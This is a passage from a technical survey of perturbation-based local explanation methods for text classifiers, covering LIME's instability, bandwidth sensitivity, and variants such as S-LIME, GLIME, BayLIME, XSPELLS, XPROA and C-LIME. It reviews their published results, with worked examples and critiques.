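*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) introduces FRED, a method that does not fit a surrogate. FRED scores a word by how far the classifier's average score over variants lacking that word falls below its average over all variants. It scores sets of words the same way, so it can find words that matter only together. By default, it removes each word with probability 1/2 and draws about 3,000 variants, which gives a 95% chance that any given set of up to ten words is missing from at least one variant. However, a set of ten words is missing from only about three of the 3,000 variants,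 far too few for a reliable average, so FRED's scores for large sets should also vary between runs.

### Measuring disagreement

The most common measure of stability is the Jaccard index. It compares two sets of top-ranked words by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five words that share four have an index of 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores the order of the words, so *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) calculates it separately for the top one, the top two and so on up to five.

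High values are easy to reach when the lists are long compared with the text. Two random selections of 20 words from a text with 40 distinct words have an index of about 0.33, and if the text has only 20 distinct words, the index is always 1.

*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses Kendall's W, which compares complete rankings and ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order). Since two runs can produce the same ranking with different weights, it adds a measure of how much each feature's rank varies, with important features counting more.

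All of these measures compare repeated runs on one input. Some researchers instead change the input slightly and check whether the explanation stays the same. A method can be consistent in one of these ways without the other. For example, a method with no random step gives identical explanations every time it runs on the same text, but may give a very different one if a single word changes.

### Disagreement caused by the bandwidth

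Drawing more variants does not remove the effect of the bandwidth, because the limit the weights converge to depends on the bandwidth. This is how the weight of "came" could change sign in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiment.

Joint effects between words can make a word's weight change sign as the bandwidth changes. Suppose the classifier gives the long review containing "not bad" a score of 0.7 instead of 0.5 when both words are missing. The weight of "bad" is then −0.05 at a very large bandwidth, about +0.1 at the default and close to +0.5 at a very small one.

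Not every explanation is this sensitive. In the "food" example, bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35 ranked the words in the same order, although the runs at 0.05 varied more. Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring the sensitivity directly by drawing many pairs of bandwidths from a reasonable range, dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bandwidth for each pair, and taking the median. They note that people usually try several bandwidths and see which explanation makes sense, which invites bias. In effect, this selects explanations for being plausible rather than for being faithful to the classifier.

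### Drawing enough variants

The simplest way to make runs agree is to draw more variants. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel et al. (2020) explained a neural classifier of cancer pathology reports with 100,000 variants per report, 20 times LIME's default. They asked for the 40 most relevant words and found the output stable when they repeated runs on a sample of the reports. Each explanation requires classifying all 100,000 variants, and the user does not know in advance whether 10,000 would be enough.

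S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, chooses the number automatically. It builds the list of features one at a time, and at each step it adds the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the scores that the surrogate does not yet reproduce. Before it accepts the best candidate, it tests whether the candidate's lead over the runner-up would probably survive a new draw of variants. If the lead is too small, it increases the number of variants from n to

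n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

and starts again. Z_α is the threshold of the test, measured in standard errors, and Z_p is the lead actually observed, in the same units. With the usual threshold of 1.645 and a lead of 0.84 after 1,000 variants, S-LIME would draw about 3,800.

Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records, with 25 measurements per hour (600 features). For each of two patients, they ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times. LIME's Jaccard index was between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on the patient and the number of top features compared, and S-LIME's was between 0.78 and 1.0. On a smaller medical dataset with 30 features, the index for the top five features was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME.

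LIME had only 1,000 variants in these tests, while S-LIME could draw up to 100,000 for the sepsis network. The gains therefore show how much extra variants help, but not whether S-LIME uses them more efficiently than LIME would. S-LIME needs the cap because no number of variants can establish a ranking between two equally important features. Such ties seem likely in text, where a review may praise a film with several interchangeable adjectives.

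### Sampling where the proximity weights are large

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace much of LIME's instability on images to tiny proximity weights. LIME divides an image into regions and creates variants by removing each region with probability 1/2. With 20 regions and a bandwidth of 0.25, their formula gives a proximity weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ to a variant missing half its regions, and only about 10⁻⁷ to one missing a single region. Almost no variant influences the fit, so the penalty on the surrogate's weights dominates and pushes them towards zero. Their remaining values depend on which few variants happened to count.

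GLIME builds the proximity weights into the sampling. A variant that should count twice as much is sampled twice as often, so all variants can have the same weight in the fit. The binomial version keeps each region independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth. Its explanations converge to the same limit as LIME's, without wasting most of the variants. At the default bandwidth, LIME's Jaccard index between runs for the top 20 regions was about 0.4 even with over 2,000 variants, while GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400.

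Tan and colleagues also claim that GLIME converges exponentially faster than LIME, because their bound for LIME grows exponentially with the number of regions and their bound for GLIME does not. Each bound gives a sufficient number of variants, which can be far larger than the number needed, as Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem shows. Comparing the bounds therefore doesn't establish how much faster GLIME is.

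GLIME's stability at the smallest bandwidth may also come from variants that almost never remove a region. With 1,024 variants, the binomial version reached a Jaccard index of 0.998 at a bandwidth of 0.25, but only 0.77 at 0.5 and 0.66 at 5. By the published formula, a given region is removed in only about one in nine million variants at a bandwidth of 0.25. If the experiments followed that formula, nearly every run consisted entirely of copies of the intact image, and such runs would agree perfectly because they contain no information about any region.

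In a test on 100 film reviews with a smaller relative of BERT, GLIME was again more stable than LIME, especially at small bandwidths. Text LIME has much less trouble with instability at its default settings, where a variant with half its words removed gets a proximity weight of 0.50, so thousands of variants affect the fit. GLIME's approach becomes more useful for text when a user wants a narrower neighbourhood than the default.

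### Adding prior knowledge or removing chance

BayLIME, the method of Zhao and colleagues, combines the weights from the current run with an earlier estimate. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal proximity weights, the result is

weight = [λ / (λ + αwn)] · μ₀ + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] · β_data

where μ₀ is the earlier estimate, β_data is the estimate from the n new variants, w is their proximity weight, and λ and α express confidence in the two sources. If λ is 300 and αwn is 100, three quarters of the final weight comes from the earlier estimate. This estimate can come from explanations of similar inputs, from another explanation method or from tests of the classifier.

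Zhao and colleagues designed the method for cases where running the classifier is slow. On their hardware, a limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100 variants of an image, and three LIME runs of that size gave noticeably different explanations. The earlier estimate doesn't depend on the random draw or the bandwidth, so using it reduces the effect of both.

That independence is also a danger, because as λ grows, the new scores matter less, and in the extreme case every run returns the earlier estimate. LIME's own penalty has a similar effect, because it is equivalent to an earlier estimate of zero for every word. An explanation that relies heavily on similar texts would be most misleading for unusual texts, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

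*DLIME* (2019) removes random sampling, so repeated runs always agree. It groups the classifier's training examples into clusters, finds the cluster most common among the input's nearest neighbours, and fits a linear model to the examples in that cluster. But those examples may lie far from the input, and Tan and colleagues warn that the result may be a poor local approximation. Zhou and colleagues add that the method needs the training data and works less well when there are few examples nearby. The problem is worse for text because two real reviews seldom differ in only a few words, so comparing their scores reveals little about the effect of any single word.

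### Stable but wrong

Runs can agree perfectly and still give a useless explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a long review positive (score 1) if it contains both "not" and "bad" or neither of them, and negative (score 0) if it contains exactly one. Each word by itself changes the score by −1, and having both adds a further +2. At a very large bandwidth, each word's weight includes half of that +2, so both weights are −1 + 1 = 0. With enough variants, every run would give both words a weight near zero, although the score depends only on them. Measuring local fidelity would reveal the failure, because the surrogate's R² would be close to zero.

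Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, measured both properties for several methods on six tabular datasets, with three neural networks for each. They measured stability as the Jaccard index between the top five features before and after adding a little noise to the input. Some of their results show how far the two properties can diverge. CALIME, which appears in one row, is a variant of LIME that accounts for causal relations between features.

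| Method | Data and network | Stability | Local fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Income, TabNet | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LIME | Credit default, TabTransformer | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| LIME | Mushrooms, TabTransformer | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| CALIME | Breast cancer, simple network | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| LIME | Forest cover, simple network | 0.31 | 0.03 |

On the credit data, LIME selected the same five features every time, but its surrogate reproduced less than half of the variation in the network's scores. GLIME was slightly more stable than LIME on average (0.90 against 0.88), but both had an average R² of 0.50. One would expect this if GLIME reaches the same limit as LIME with less noise.

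ABLE, the method that Khadka and colleagues propose, uses its surrogate to describe the boundary between the classes. It starts from points close to the input and moves each one just far enough to change the predicted class, then moves it back just across the boundary. This produces pairs of points on either side of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to them. Its four versions had an average R² between 0.83 and 0.91 and an average stability between 0.90 and 0.93. The R² comparison is somewhat biased towards ABLE, because the researchers tested each method on its own kind of neighbourhood, and ABLE's was small. Unlike LIME's weights, ABLE's show which changes would move the input across the boundary, even if the boundary is far away and the scores near the input depend on other features.

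Khadka and colleagues leave text for future work. ABLE moves points by small numerical steps, and a word such as "bad" cannot be changed by a small numerical amount. To use the method on text, a program would first have to represent the text as a vector that allows such steps.

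## Sampling in the latent space of a text generator

An autoencoder represents texts in a form that can be changed by small numerical amounts. It consists of two neural networks trained together, an encoder that turns a text into a vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into a text. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. An explanation program that uses the latent space works in five steps.

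1. It encodes the text as a vector z.
2. It moves z in various directions, which produces a set of new vectors.
3. It decodes each new vector into a sentence.
4. It runs the classifier on each sentence and records the label or score.
5. It fits the surrogate to the results.

The classifier receives only the decoded sentences, so the method still works on any classifier. The autoencoder needs no labels and can learn from any large collection of similar texts. If it works well, the variants of "the soup was bland" are sentences such as "the soup was good" or "the salad was bland".

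### Variational and adversarial autoencoders

An autoencoder that learns only to reproduce its input may scatter its vectors and leave large gaps between them. A vector from one of these gaps can decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is designed to close the gaps. For each text, its encoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate, and the decoder must reconstruct the text from a vector drawn at random from that distribution. Training minimises

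reconstruction loss + λ · KL

The reconstruction loss is high when the decoder gives the original words a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the text's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2, which is zero only if μ is 0 and σ is 1.

These two terms conflict. Reconstruction is easiest when each text has its own narrow region, but if KL fell to zero for every text, all texts would share one distribution and the vector would carry no information. If λ is too small, however, the VAE behaves like an ordinary autoencoder, as *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) points out.

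Text decoders tend to ignore the vector because they produce one word at a time and can often predict the next word from the previous ones. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) reports that a VAE for sentences stored very little in the vector unless some of the previous words were hidden from the decoder during training. According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), hiding words helps because the decoder no longer has enough context to recover the next word and has to rely on the vector. Another remedy, annealing, raises λ gradually during training. Without annealing, the VAE in *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* produced nearly the same sentences from different vectors. An explanation program using such a VAE would build much the same neighbourhood for every text.

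When training succeeds, moving the vector is a reasonable way to make variants. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, the sentences on a path between two random points were grammatical, and neighbouring sentences usually had a similar topic and structure.

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) describes the adversarial autoencoder, which replaces the KL term with a third network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors from vectors drawn from a chosen distribution, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. This controls the overall distribution of the vectors while still allowing each text to have its own vector.

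The denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE) from *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) also removes or alters some words of each input text during training, and the decoder must produce the original. If "the soup was hot" and "the soup was cold" both lose their last word, the encoder receives "the soup was" both times and returns the same vector, from which the decoder has to recover either sentence. Training therefore tends to place texts that share most of their words close together.

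### XSPELLS

ABELE, a method by Guidotti and colleagues, used an adversarial autoencoder to explain image classifiers. *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars* (Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2020) adapted the idea to short texts. Its method, XSPELLS, uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) with 500 latent dimensions. XSPELLS draws 600 random latent vectors, keeps the 200 nearest to the vector of the text being explained, decodes them into sentences and runs the classifier on those sentences.

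If fewer than 40% of the sentences have one of the two labels, a procedure called SMOTE adds points by interpolating between existing points with that label. In its standard form, SMOTE gives the new points the rarer label without running the classifier, so part of the surrogate's training data may not reflect the classifier.

The surrogate is a decision tree that splits on latent coordinates, for example whether coordinate 212 is below 0.4. Such a rule would mean nothing to a user, so XSPELLS uses the tree only to select sentences. It shows the user five exemplars, which are the nearest sentences that have the same label as the text and follow the same path through the tree. It also shows five counter-exemplars, which are the nearest sentences that have a different label and don't satisfy the conditions of that path. It lists the five most frequent words in each group.

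In one example, a random forest gave a negative label to a film review that praised the camera work but complained of "surprisingly shoddy makeup work". LIME gave its largest weight to "work". One of XSPELLS's exemplars was "In the end i kept this one at two stars", and one counter-exemplar was "A film that plays things so nice n safe". Lampridis and colleagues consider these sentences more informative than LIME's weights because they show the user other wordings with a similar meaning. But the sentences share almost no words with the review, so the user can't tell which part of the review led to the label.

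The nearest counter-exemplars can be almost identical to one another. An extended version of XSPELLS therefore selects a set S of counter-exemplars that aims to maximise

(number of points covered by S) − λ · (sum of the distances from S to the text)

Each counter-exemplar covers its five nearest candidates, including itself, and λ is 1/(2d₀), where d₀ is the distance from the text to the nearest candidate. The program repeatedly adds the candidate with the largest gain. It counts the distance penalty twice in the gain, so the gain is the number of newly covered points minus d/d₀, where d is the candidate's distance from the text.

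The nearest candidate starts with a gain of 5 − 1 = 4. Suppose the program picks it, and another candidate at distance 1.2·d₀ covers only one new point. That candidate's gain is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the program rejects it. A candidate at 1.5·d₀ that covers five new points has a gain of 3.5, so it is a much better choice despite being farther away. This procedure guarantees a score of at least half the best set's coverage minus the best set's full distance penalty.

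### XSPELLS against LIME

Lampridis and colleagues tested the first version on 5,593 tweets, to be classified as hate speech or neutral, and on 10,660 short texts about films, half positive and half negative. For each dataset they trained a random forest and a neural network with a recurrent layer. Both classifiers were weak on the film texts, with accuracies of 67% and 63%.

Fidelity was the share of variants to which the surrogate and the classifier gave the same label. The measure of stability was a coherence index, which compares the explanation of a text with those of its nearest and tenth-nearest neighbours in the test data. The index is 1 if the explanations differ in proportion to the texts.

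| Dataset and classifier | LIME's fidelity | XSPELLS's fidelity | LIME's coherence | XSPELLS's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, random forest | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Hate speech, neural network | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Film texts, random forest | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Film texts, neural network | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.09 |

The fidelity results favour XSPELLS, but they are weak evidence that it describes the classifier better, because the researchers measured the tree's fidelity on the same neighbourhood they had used to fit it. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* that a deep enough tree can separate any set of distinct points. In their tests, XSPELLS had a fidelity of 1.000 every time, although its explanations did badly on other measures.

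LIME's figures are also hard to interpret. In later tests with the extended version of XSPELLS, LIME's fidelity on the same two datasets was only between 0.21 and 0.71, with no reason given for the change. With two classes, random guesses would agree with the classifier about half the time, so the later tests probably measured something other than agreement for LIME.

Neither method was consistently better on coherence. The only statistically significant difference was for the random forest on film texts, where LIME's index was closer to 1. The index compares explanations of different texts, so it doesn't measure disagreement between runs.

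Lampridis and colleagues measured usefulness with a simple program in place of a human reader. The program received a few exemplars and counter-exemplars and gave the original text the label of whichever was most similar in wording. Its labels matched the classifier's more often with these examples than with random training texts of each class, especially when it had only one or two examples of each. The test did not include LIME, which returns no example sentences. The researchers say the method still needs an evaluation with people.

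### Interpolating from real counterfactuals

Random sampling is a poor way to find near neighbours in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Suppose XSPELLS draws its vectors from a standard normal distribution in 500 dimensions, and the text's vector is typical of that distribution. The text then lies about 22 units from the centre, and a random vector lies about 32 units from the text. Even the nearest of 600 random vectors is likely to be about 29 units from the text, farther than the centre.

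*XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) avoids this problem by starting from real texts. The method and its 2023 revision, XPROA, use a DAAE with 128 latent coordinates and work as follows.

1. The program takes a collection of 20,000 real texts and finds the k nearest to the text in latent space that have the opposite label. These are the landmarks. XPROAX uses 25 and XPROA uses 20.
2. It draws two landmarks at random, interpolates between their vectors, decodes the resulting points and runs the classifier on them.
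3. From each point that still has the opposite label, it interpolates towards the text's own vector. It decodes these points as well and stores them as candidates.
4. It keeps the nearest counterfactual it has just found as a new landmark. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has k new landmarks.
5. It starts another round from the new landmarks, and stops when it finds no closer counterfactuals or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
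6. It removes duplicates and keeps the n nearest candidates of each label as the neighbourhood.

The interpolation rule in XPROA gives the points

zᵢ = z_p + i · (z_q − z_p) / (s + 1), for i = 0, 1, …, s

where z_p and z_q are the two vectors and s is 10 by default. The points start at z_p and stop one step short of z_q. (Both papers print the difference as z_p − z_q, which would lead away from z_q, but their descriptions make the intended direction clear.)

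A two-dimensional example shows why the method interpolates twice. Suppose the text is at (0, 0) and labelled negative, and the classifier labels a decoded point positive if its coordinates sum to more than 2.5. The two landmarks are real positive texts at (4, 0) and (0, 4), each 4 units from the text. With s = 3, interpolation between them gives (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), all positive. The program then moves from each point towards the text. From (2, 2), it finds the following points.

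| Share of the way to the text | Point | Distance from the text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | positive |
| 1/4 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | positive |
| 1/2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | negative |
| 3/4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | negative |

The nearest counterfactual is now at (1.5, 1.5), about half as far away as the real texts. If the program had moved directly from (4, 0) to the text, the nearest counterfactual would have been (3, 0), at a distance of 3. Interpolating between landmarks let the program approach the boundary from a better direction. In the next round, the first step from (1.5, 1.5) towards the text reaches (1.125, 1.125), which is negative, so the program finds nothing closer along this path.

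The finished neighbourhood has points on both sides of the boundary. XPROA limits it to 400 texts.

### Fitting the surrogate on words

XSPELLS fits its tree to latent coordinates, but XPROAX and XPROA use latent space only to produce sentences, then fit a linear surrogate to the words in them. Cai and colleagues argue that a surrogate in latent space is an option only if we already know what the coordinates mean. XSPELLS's word frequencies don't explain the coordinates, because they have no direct connection to its surrogate. In one example in the 2023 paper, "story" was among the most common words in both the exemplars and the counter-exemplars of "i love this story".

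The surrogate ignores word order, which Cai and colleagues accept to keep the model simple. It also gives weights to words that occur only in the generated sentences, and these weights need to be interpreted differently from those of words in the text.

The decoder also makes it difficult to isolate the effect of a single word, because it often changes several words together or replaces one word with another. If every variant of "the desserts were very bland" contains either "bland" or "good" but never both, the fit cannot separate the effects of the two words. The same problem occurs when every variant either keeps both of two words or drops both.

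### Results for XPROAX and XPROA

In both papers, Cai and colleagues used Yelp restaurant reviews of at most 16 words and the titles of Amazon product reviews. The texts average fewer than nine words. The classifiers were again a random forest and a neural network with a recurrent layer. Their accuracies were 91% and 95% on Yelp, but 77% and 78% on Amazon. For each dataset, the researchers trained the DAAE on 200,000 texts.

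Their main test edits the text as the explanation suggests and measures how far the classifier's confidence in its original label falls. In the 2023 version, the program masks words that support the label and repeats words that oppose it, provided their weights exceed 0.1. It also inserts any opposing words that the method has produced from outside the text, placing them where they fit best. Cai and colleagues adapted ABELE to text by putting its genetic search algorithm into XPROA. They report the following average drops:

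| Dataset and classifier | LIME | XSPELLS | Adapted ABELE | XPROA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, random forest | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Amazon, neural network | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Yelp, random forest | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Yelp, neural network | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

XPROAX has a large lead, but part of it comes from the design of the test. Adding "terrible" to a favourable review should lower the score of any competent sentiment classifier, and LIME cannot suggest a word that is not in the text. Cai and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2021 by including a baseline that deletes up to three random words and inserts a random word with strong opposite sentiment. This baseline lowered the score by only 0.14 to 0.29 on average, compared with 0.51 to 0.83 for XPROAX, so inserting a strong word is not enough by itself to match XPROAX. A more demanding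 baseline would have deleted the words that LIME ranks highest before inserting a strong word. Without it, the results don't show how much of XPROAX's lead comes from better weights for the words in the text.

The drop in confidence per edit is a closer comparison. In the 2023 results, it was 0.32 for XPROA and 0.20 for LIME with the random forest on Amazon, but 0.32 for XPROA and 0.41 for LIME with the neural network on Yelp. Cai and colleagues attribute the Yelp result to saturation, where one edit can remove most of the confidence, so further edits only lower the average.

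The threshold of 0.1 may also have contributed to XSPELLS's poor results. XSPELLS reports word frequencies, and in several of the published examples even the most frequent words are below 0.1. If the researchers applied the same threshold to these frequencies, the program would often have had nothing to edit.

The comparison with the adapted ABELE is more informative, because that method differs from XPROA mainly in how it searches the latent space. ABELE's genetic algorithm often converged on a single sentence. For "the desserts were very bland", all five example sentences with the same label were copies of the original. This lack of variety probably explains much of the gap between the two methods.

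XPROA's linear surrogate had an R² between 0.86 and 0.93, and LIME's was between 0.76 and 0.88. The higher R² may not mean that XPROA's surrogate is more accurate, because XPROA has many more words to handle, and additional features make it easier to match the data used for fitting. Cai and colleagues find the higher R² surprising because of these additional words.

XPROA exposed an error in a neural network classifier by generating "the sausage were very good" as a variant of "the desserts were very bland". The network labelled the new sentence negative. The researchers checked the training data and found that "sausage" was rare but occurred more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. The network had apparently learned to treat the word as a sign of a bad review.

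The evidence on stability is mixed. In 2021, Cai and colleagues compared explanations of hand-picked two-word reviews. In "great food", LIME gave "great" a weight of 0.70 and "food" −0.24. In "horrible food", it gave "horrible" 0.04 and "food" −0.02, although the network classified the review as negative with certainty. XPROAX gave "horrible" 0.45. The researchers suspect that LIME had too few variants to work with.

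Another explanation also fits the numbers. On a two-word text, LIME's default fit depends almost entirely on the two one-word variants, so the difference between the weights is close to the difference between those variants' scores. For "great food" this difference is 0.94. If "great" alone scored close to 1, the network must have given "food" alone a probability of only about 0.06 of being positive. Deleting "horrible" from "horrible food" would then barely change the result, because the network already rates "food" alone as negative. LIME's small weight probably describes the effect of deleting "horrible" correctly, while XPROAX's larger weight reflects the effect of replacing it with another adjective.

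The 2023 test was more systematic. Cai and colleagues combined 20 adjectives with 10 nouns that the network scored as neutral on their own, and put each pair into five short templates, such as "The soup is terrible". They measured how similar the two words' weights were across the five versions, with 1 meaning identical proportions. LIME scored 0.82, the adapted ABELE 0.86 and XPROA 0.78. The researchers attribute XPROA's lower stability in this test to the variety of its neighbourhoods.

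XPROA is also slow. It took 4 to 17 seconds per explanation on a laptop with a graphics processor, while LIME took about a tenth of a second or less. The adapted ABELE took one to three minutes.

### What the generator must be able to do

Cai and colleagues name two properties a generator needs. It must reconstruct the text, so that decoding its vector z returns the original or something very close to it. It must also preserve locality, meaning similar texts have nearby vectors.

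If reconstruction fails, the program explores the neighbourhood of a different text. Even when the text is reconstructed perfectly, locality can fail, so that a small step in the latent space leads to an unrelated sentence. A proximity weight based on latent distance would then give that sentence a large influence on the fit.

To see how much the generator matters, Cai and colleagues ran XPROA on the Amazon neural network with DAAEs and VAEs of four sizes that were otherwise identical.

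| Latent coordinates | DAAE: reconstruction loss | DAAE: confidence drop | VAE: reconstruction loss | VAE: confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.8 | 0.46 | 25.2 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 5.5 | 0.53 | 25.7 | 0.27 |
| 96 | 4.2 | 0.56 | 27.0 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 0.57 | 27.8 | 0.33 |

With the DAAE, explanations improved as reconstruction improved. With the VAE, adding coordinates did not improve reconstruction, and the confidence drop was always slightly below the 0.34 that LIME achieved on the same classifier. XPROA thus lost its advantage over LIME when the VAE replaced the DAAE and the rest of the method stayed the same.

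One text in the test was "stay the hell away from this book". The DAAE produced variants such as "stay the hell away for this book", while the VAE produced variants such as "where s roy with the rest?" and "where s the new wave". A surrogate fitted to sentences like the VAE's cannot show how "stay" and "away" affect the classifier, because those sentences contain neither word.

The experiment does not separate the effects of reconstruction quality and locality. The VAE was much worse at reconstruction, and its latent space may also have been less orderly. Testing a generator with good reconstruction but poor locality would have shown how much locality matters by itself.

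XSPELLS had the same difficulty with reconstruction. Lampridis and colleagues measured the average distance between a text and its reconstruction, where 0 means the same words in the same proportions and 1 means no words in common. They found a distance of 0.26 for the hate speech data and 0.59 for the film texts, and concede that the method's performance is "strictly dependent" on the autoencoder.

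In later tests with the extended version, a VAE that had already seen the texts in training had errors of 0.26 and 0.58 on the two datasets, while one that had not seen them had errors of about 0.95 on both. A larger VAE pretrained on Wikipedia also had an error of 0.95. It may have preserved some of the meaning in different words, but it lost nearly all the original words, which are the ones a user wants explained.

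### One opaque model to explain another

Cai and colleagues consider the generator's opacity a serious objection to generator-based explanations, including their own. They point out that a small change to the generator's training or structure can affect the result, and that generators can carry biases from their training data. They propose that generators pass some form of certification before anyone uses them for explanations. They also built an alternative, XPROB, which edits real texts by rules that a person can follow.

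One argument for generators is that the classifier's scores are genuine regardless of where the sentences come from. If the network labels "the sausage were very good" negative, anyone can check this by entering the sentence. The generator only determines which sentences the surrogate is trained on, and a user can read them and discard an explanation whose variants are unrelated to the text.

This defence works better for individual sentences than for weights, because a weight summarises hundreds of sentences and the user can't see which others the generator might have produced. If the generator nearly always replaces "bland" with a word of praise, the weight of "bland" will reflect that substitution as well as the classifier's behaviour. Words outside the generator's vocabulary can't appear in any decoded variant, so the surrogate has no basis for giving them a weight, however strongly the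 classifier responds to them.

A program can easily detect some of this risk before fitting the surrogate by decoding the text's own vector and comparing the result with the original. If important words have changed, or if the classifier's score is very different, the neighbourhood is in the wrong place. The program can also repeat the explanation with a second generator and report only the weights that remain similar. Neither check reveals a bias that both generators share, and the second requires training another generator on a large collection of texts.

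## Sampling in the classifier's own hidden layers

A neural classifier already turns every text into vectors, so an explanation program can perturb those vectors instead of training a separate text generator. The program needs access to the classifier's internals to read the vectors at some layer, change them and run the remaining layers on the result. A classifier available only through a web service normally doesn't provide that access.

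The changed vector may also not correspond to any text. Before BERT adds position information, its input embeddings are only about 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, so a random step from one almost never lands on another. The classifier still returns a score, but nobody can read the variant to judge whether the score makes sense.

### Noise on the input embeddings

The simplest version adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the input embeddings and fits a linear surrogate with one weight per coordinate. The fit counts all noisy copies equally, because the noise already keeps most of them near the original. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) call this method C-LIME, for "continuous LIME", and prove that the surrogate's weights converge to the output of SmoothGrad, which averages the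 classifier's gradient over noisy copies of the input.

The proof is short in one dimension. Let a be the noisy value, normally distributed with mean x, standard deviation σ and density φ. The derivative of the density is φ′(a) = −(a − x)φ(a)/σ², so integration by parts gives

E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a)φ(a) da = −∫ f(a)φ′(a) da = E[(a − x)f(a)] / σ²

This is Stein's identity. The left side is the average gradient, which is also the gradient of a smoothed classifier whose score at x is the average of f over the noise. The right side is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a, which is the slope of the least-squares line. If the noise is independent across coordinates, the same calculation applies to each coordinate.

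The equality holds for any amount of noise. For f(a) = a³ at x = 0, the plain gradient is zero, while the average gradient and the fitted slope are both 3σ², or 0.03 if σ is 0.1. As σ shrinks, both approach the plain gradient. Han and colleagues describe C-LIME and SmoothGrad as using the same neighbourhood with different losses, since C-LIME matches the classifier's outputs and SmoothGrad matches its slopes.

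In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the sufficient number of variants grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d·log d for C-LIME, where d is the number of coordinates. In their experiments, on data with 2, 11 and 15 features, the two methods agreed closely after 100 variants. But a text of 20 tokens has 20 × 768 = 15,360 coordinates in BERT. Least squares has no unique solution when there are fewer variants than weights, so LIME's usual 5,000 variants would not be enough to determine the weights. A penalty on large weights makes the solution unique but shrinks the weights. Fitting this surrogate has little benefit when gradients are available, because one backward pass through the network gives all 15,360 slopes.

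Agarwal and colleagues also proved that more noise makes explanations steadier. The rate at which an explanation can change between nearby inputs has an upper limit proportional to the classifier's largest gradient divided by σ. This guarantee is weaker for text because replacing one word can move its embedding far enough that the two sentences still have very different explanations.

### From coordinates to words

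To score each word, the program has to combine each token's 768 weights. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) compare four common rules for doing this in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, and a token had embedding (2, 1) and gradient (0.3, −0.4).

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.3 − 0.4) / 2 | −0.05 |
| L1 norm | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
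| L2 norm | √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 2 · 0.3 − 1 · 0.4 | +0.2 |

The two norms are never negative, so they can't show which class a word supports. The mean has a sign, but it measures the effect of raising all coordinates equally, and that direction has no particular meaning. Gradient × input measures how fast the score rises as the embedding gets longer. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method gave the word "questionable" a large weight, but only gradient × input and LIME marked it as negative.

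They also worked out how the gradient and LIME differ for a small classifier with a single attention layer, which determines how much each token contributes to the result. LIME's weight for a word is roughly proportional to the word's contribution minus a placeholder's contribution in the same position. A word that contributes as much as the placeholder therefore gets a weight near zero, even if the score is very sensitive to the word's embedding. The gradient includes a term for how the attention shifts when the embedding changes, and it does not involve a placeholder.

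*MASE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) perturbs each word as a whole, so it needs no combining rule. Apart from normalising the vectors' lengths, it multiplies all 768 coordinates of a word's embedding by one random factor close to 1. It then fits one weight per word, so a text of 20 tokens needs 20 weights instead of 15,360. By Stein's identity, each weight converges to the average slope of the score with respect to that word's factor, which is a smoothed version of gradient × input.

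In the two-word example, let c₁ and c₂ be the factors for "not" and "bad". The surrogate with an extra feature for the pair, which matched all four scores, then becomes

0.5 − 0.1c₁ − 0.4c₂ + 0.9c₁c₂

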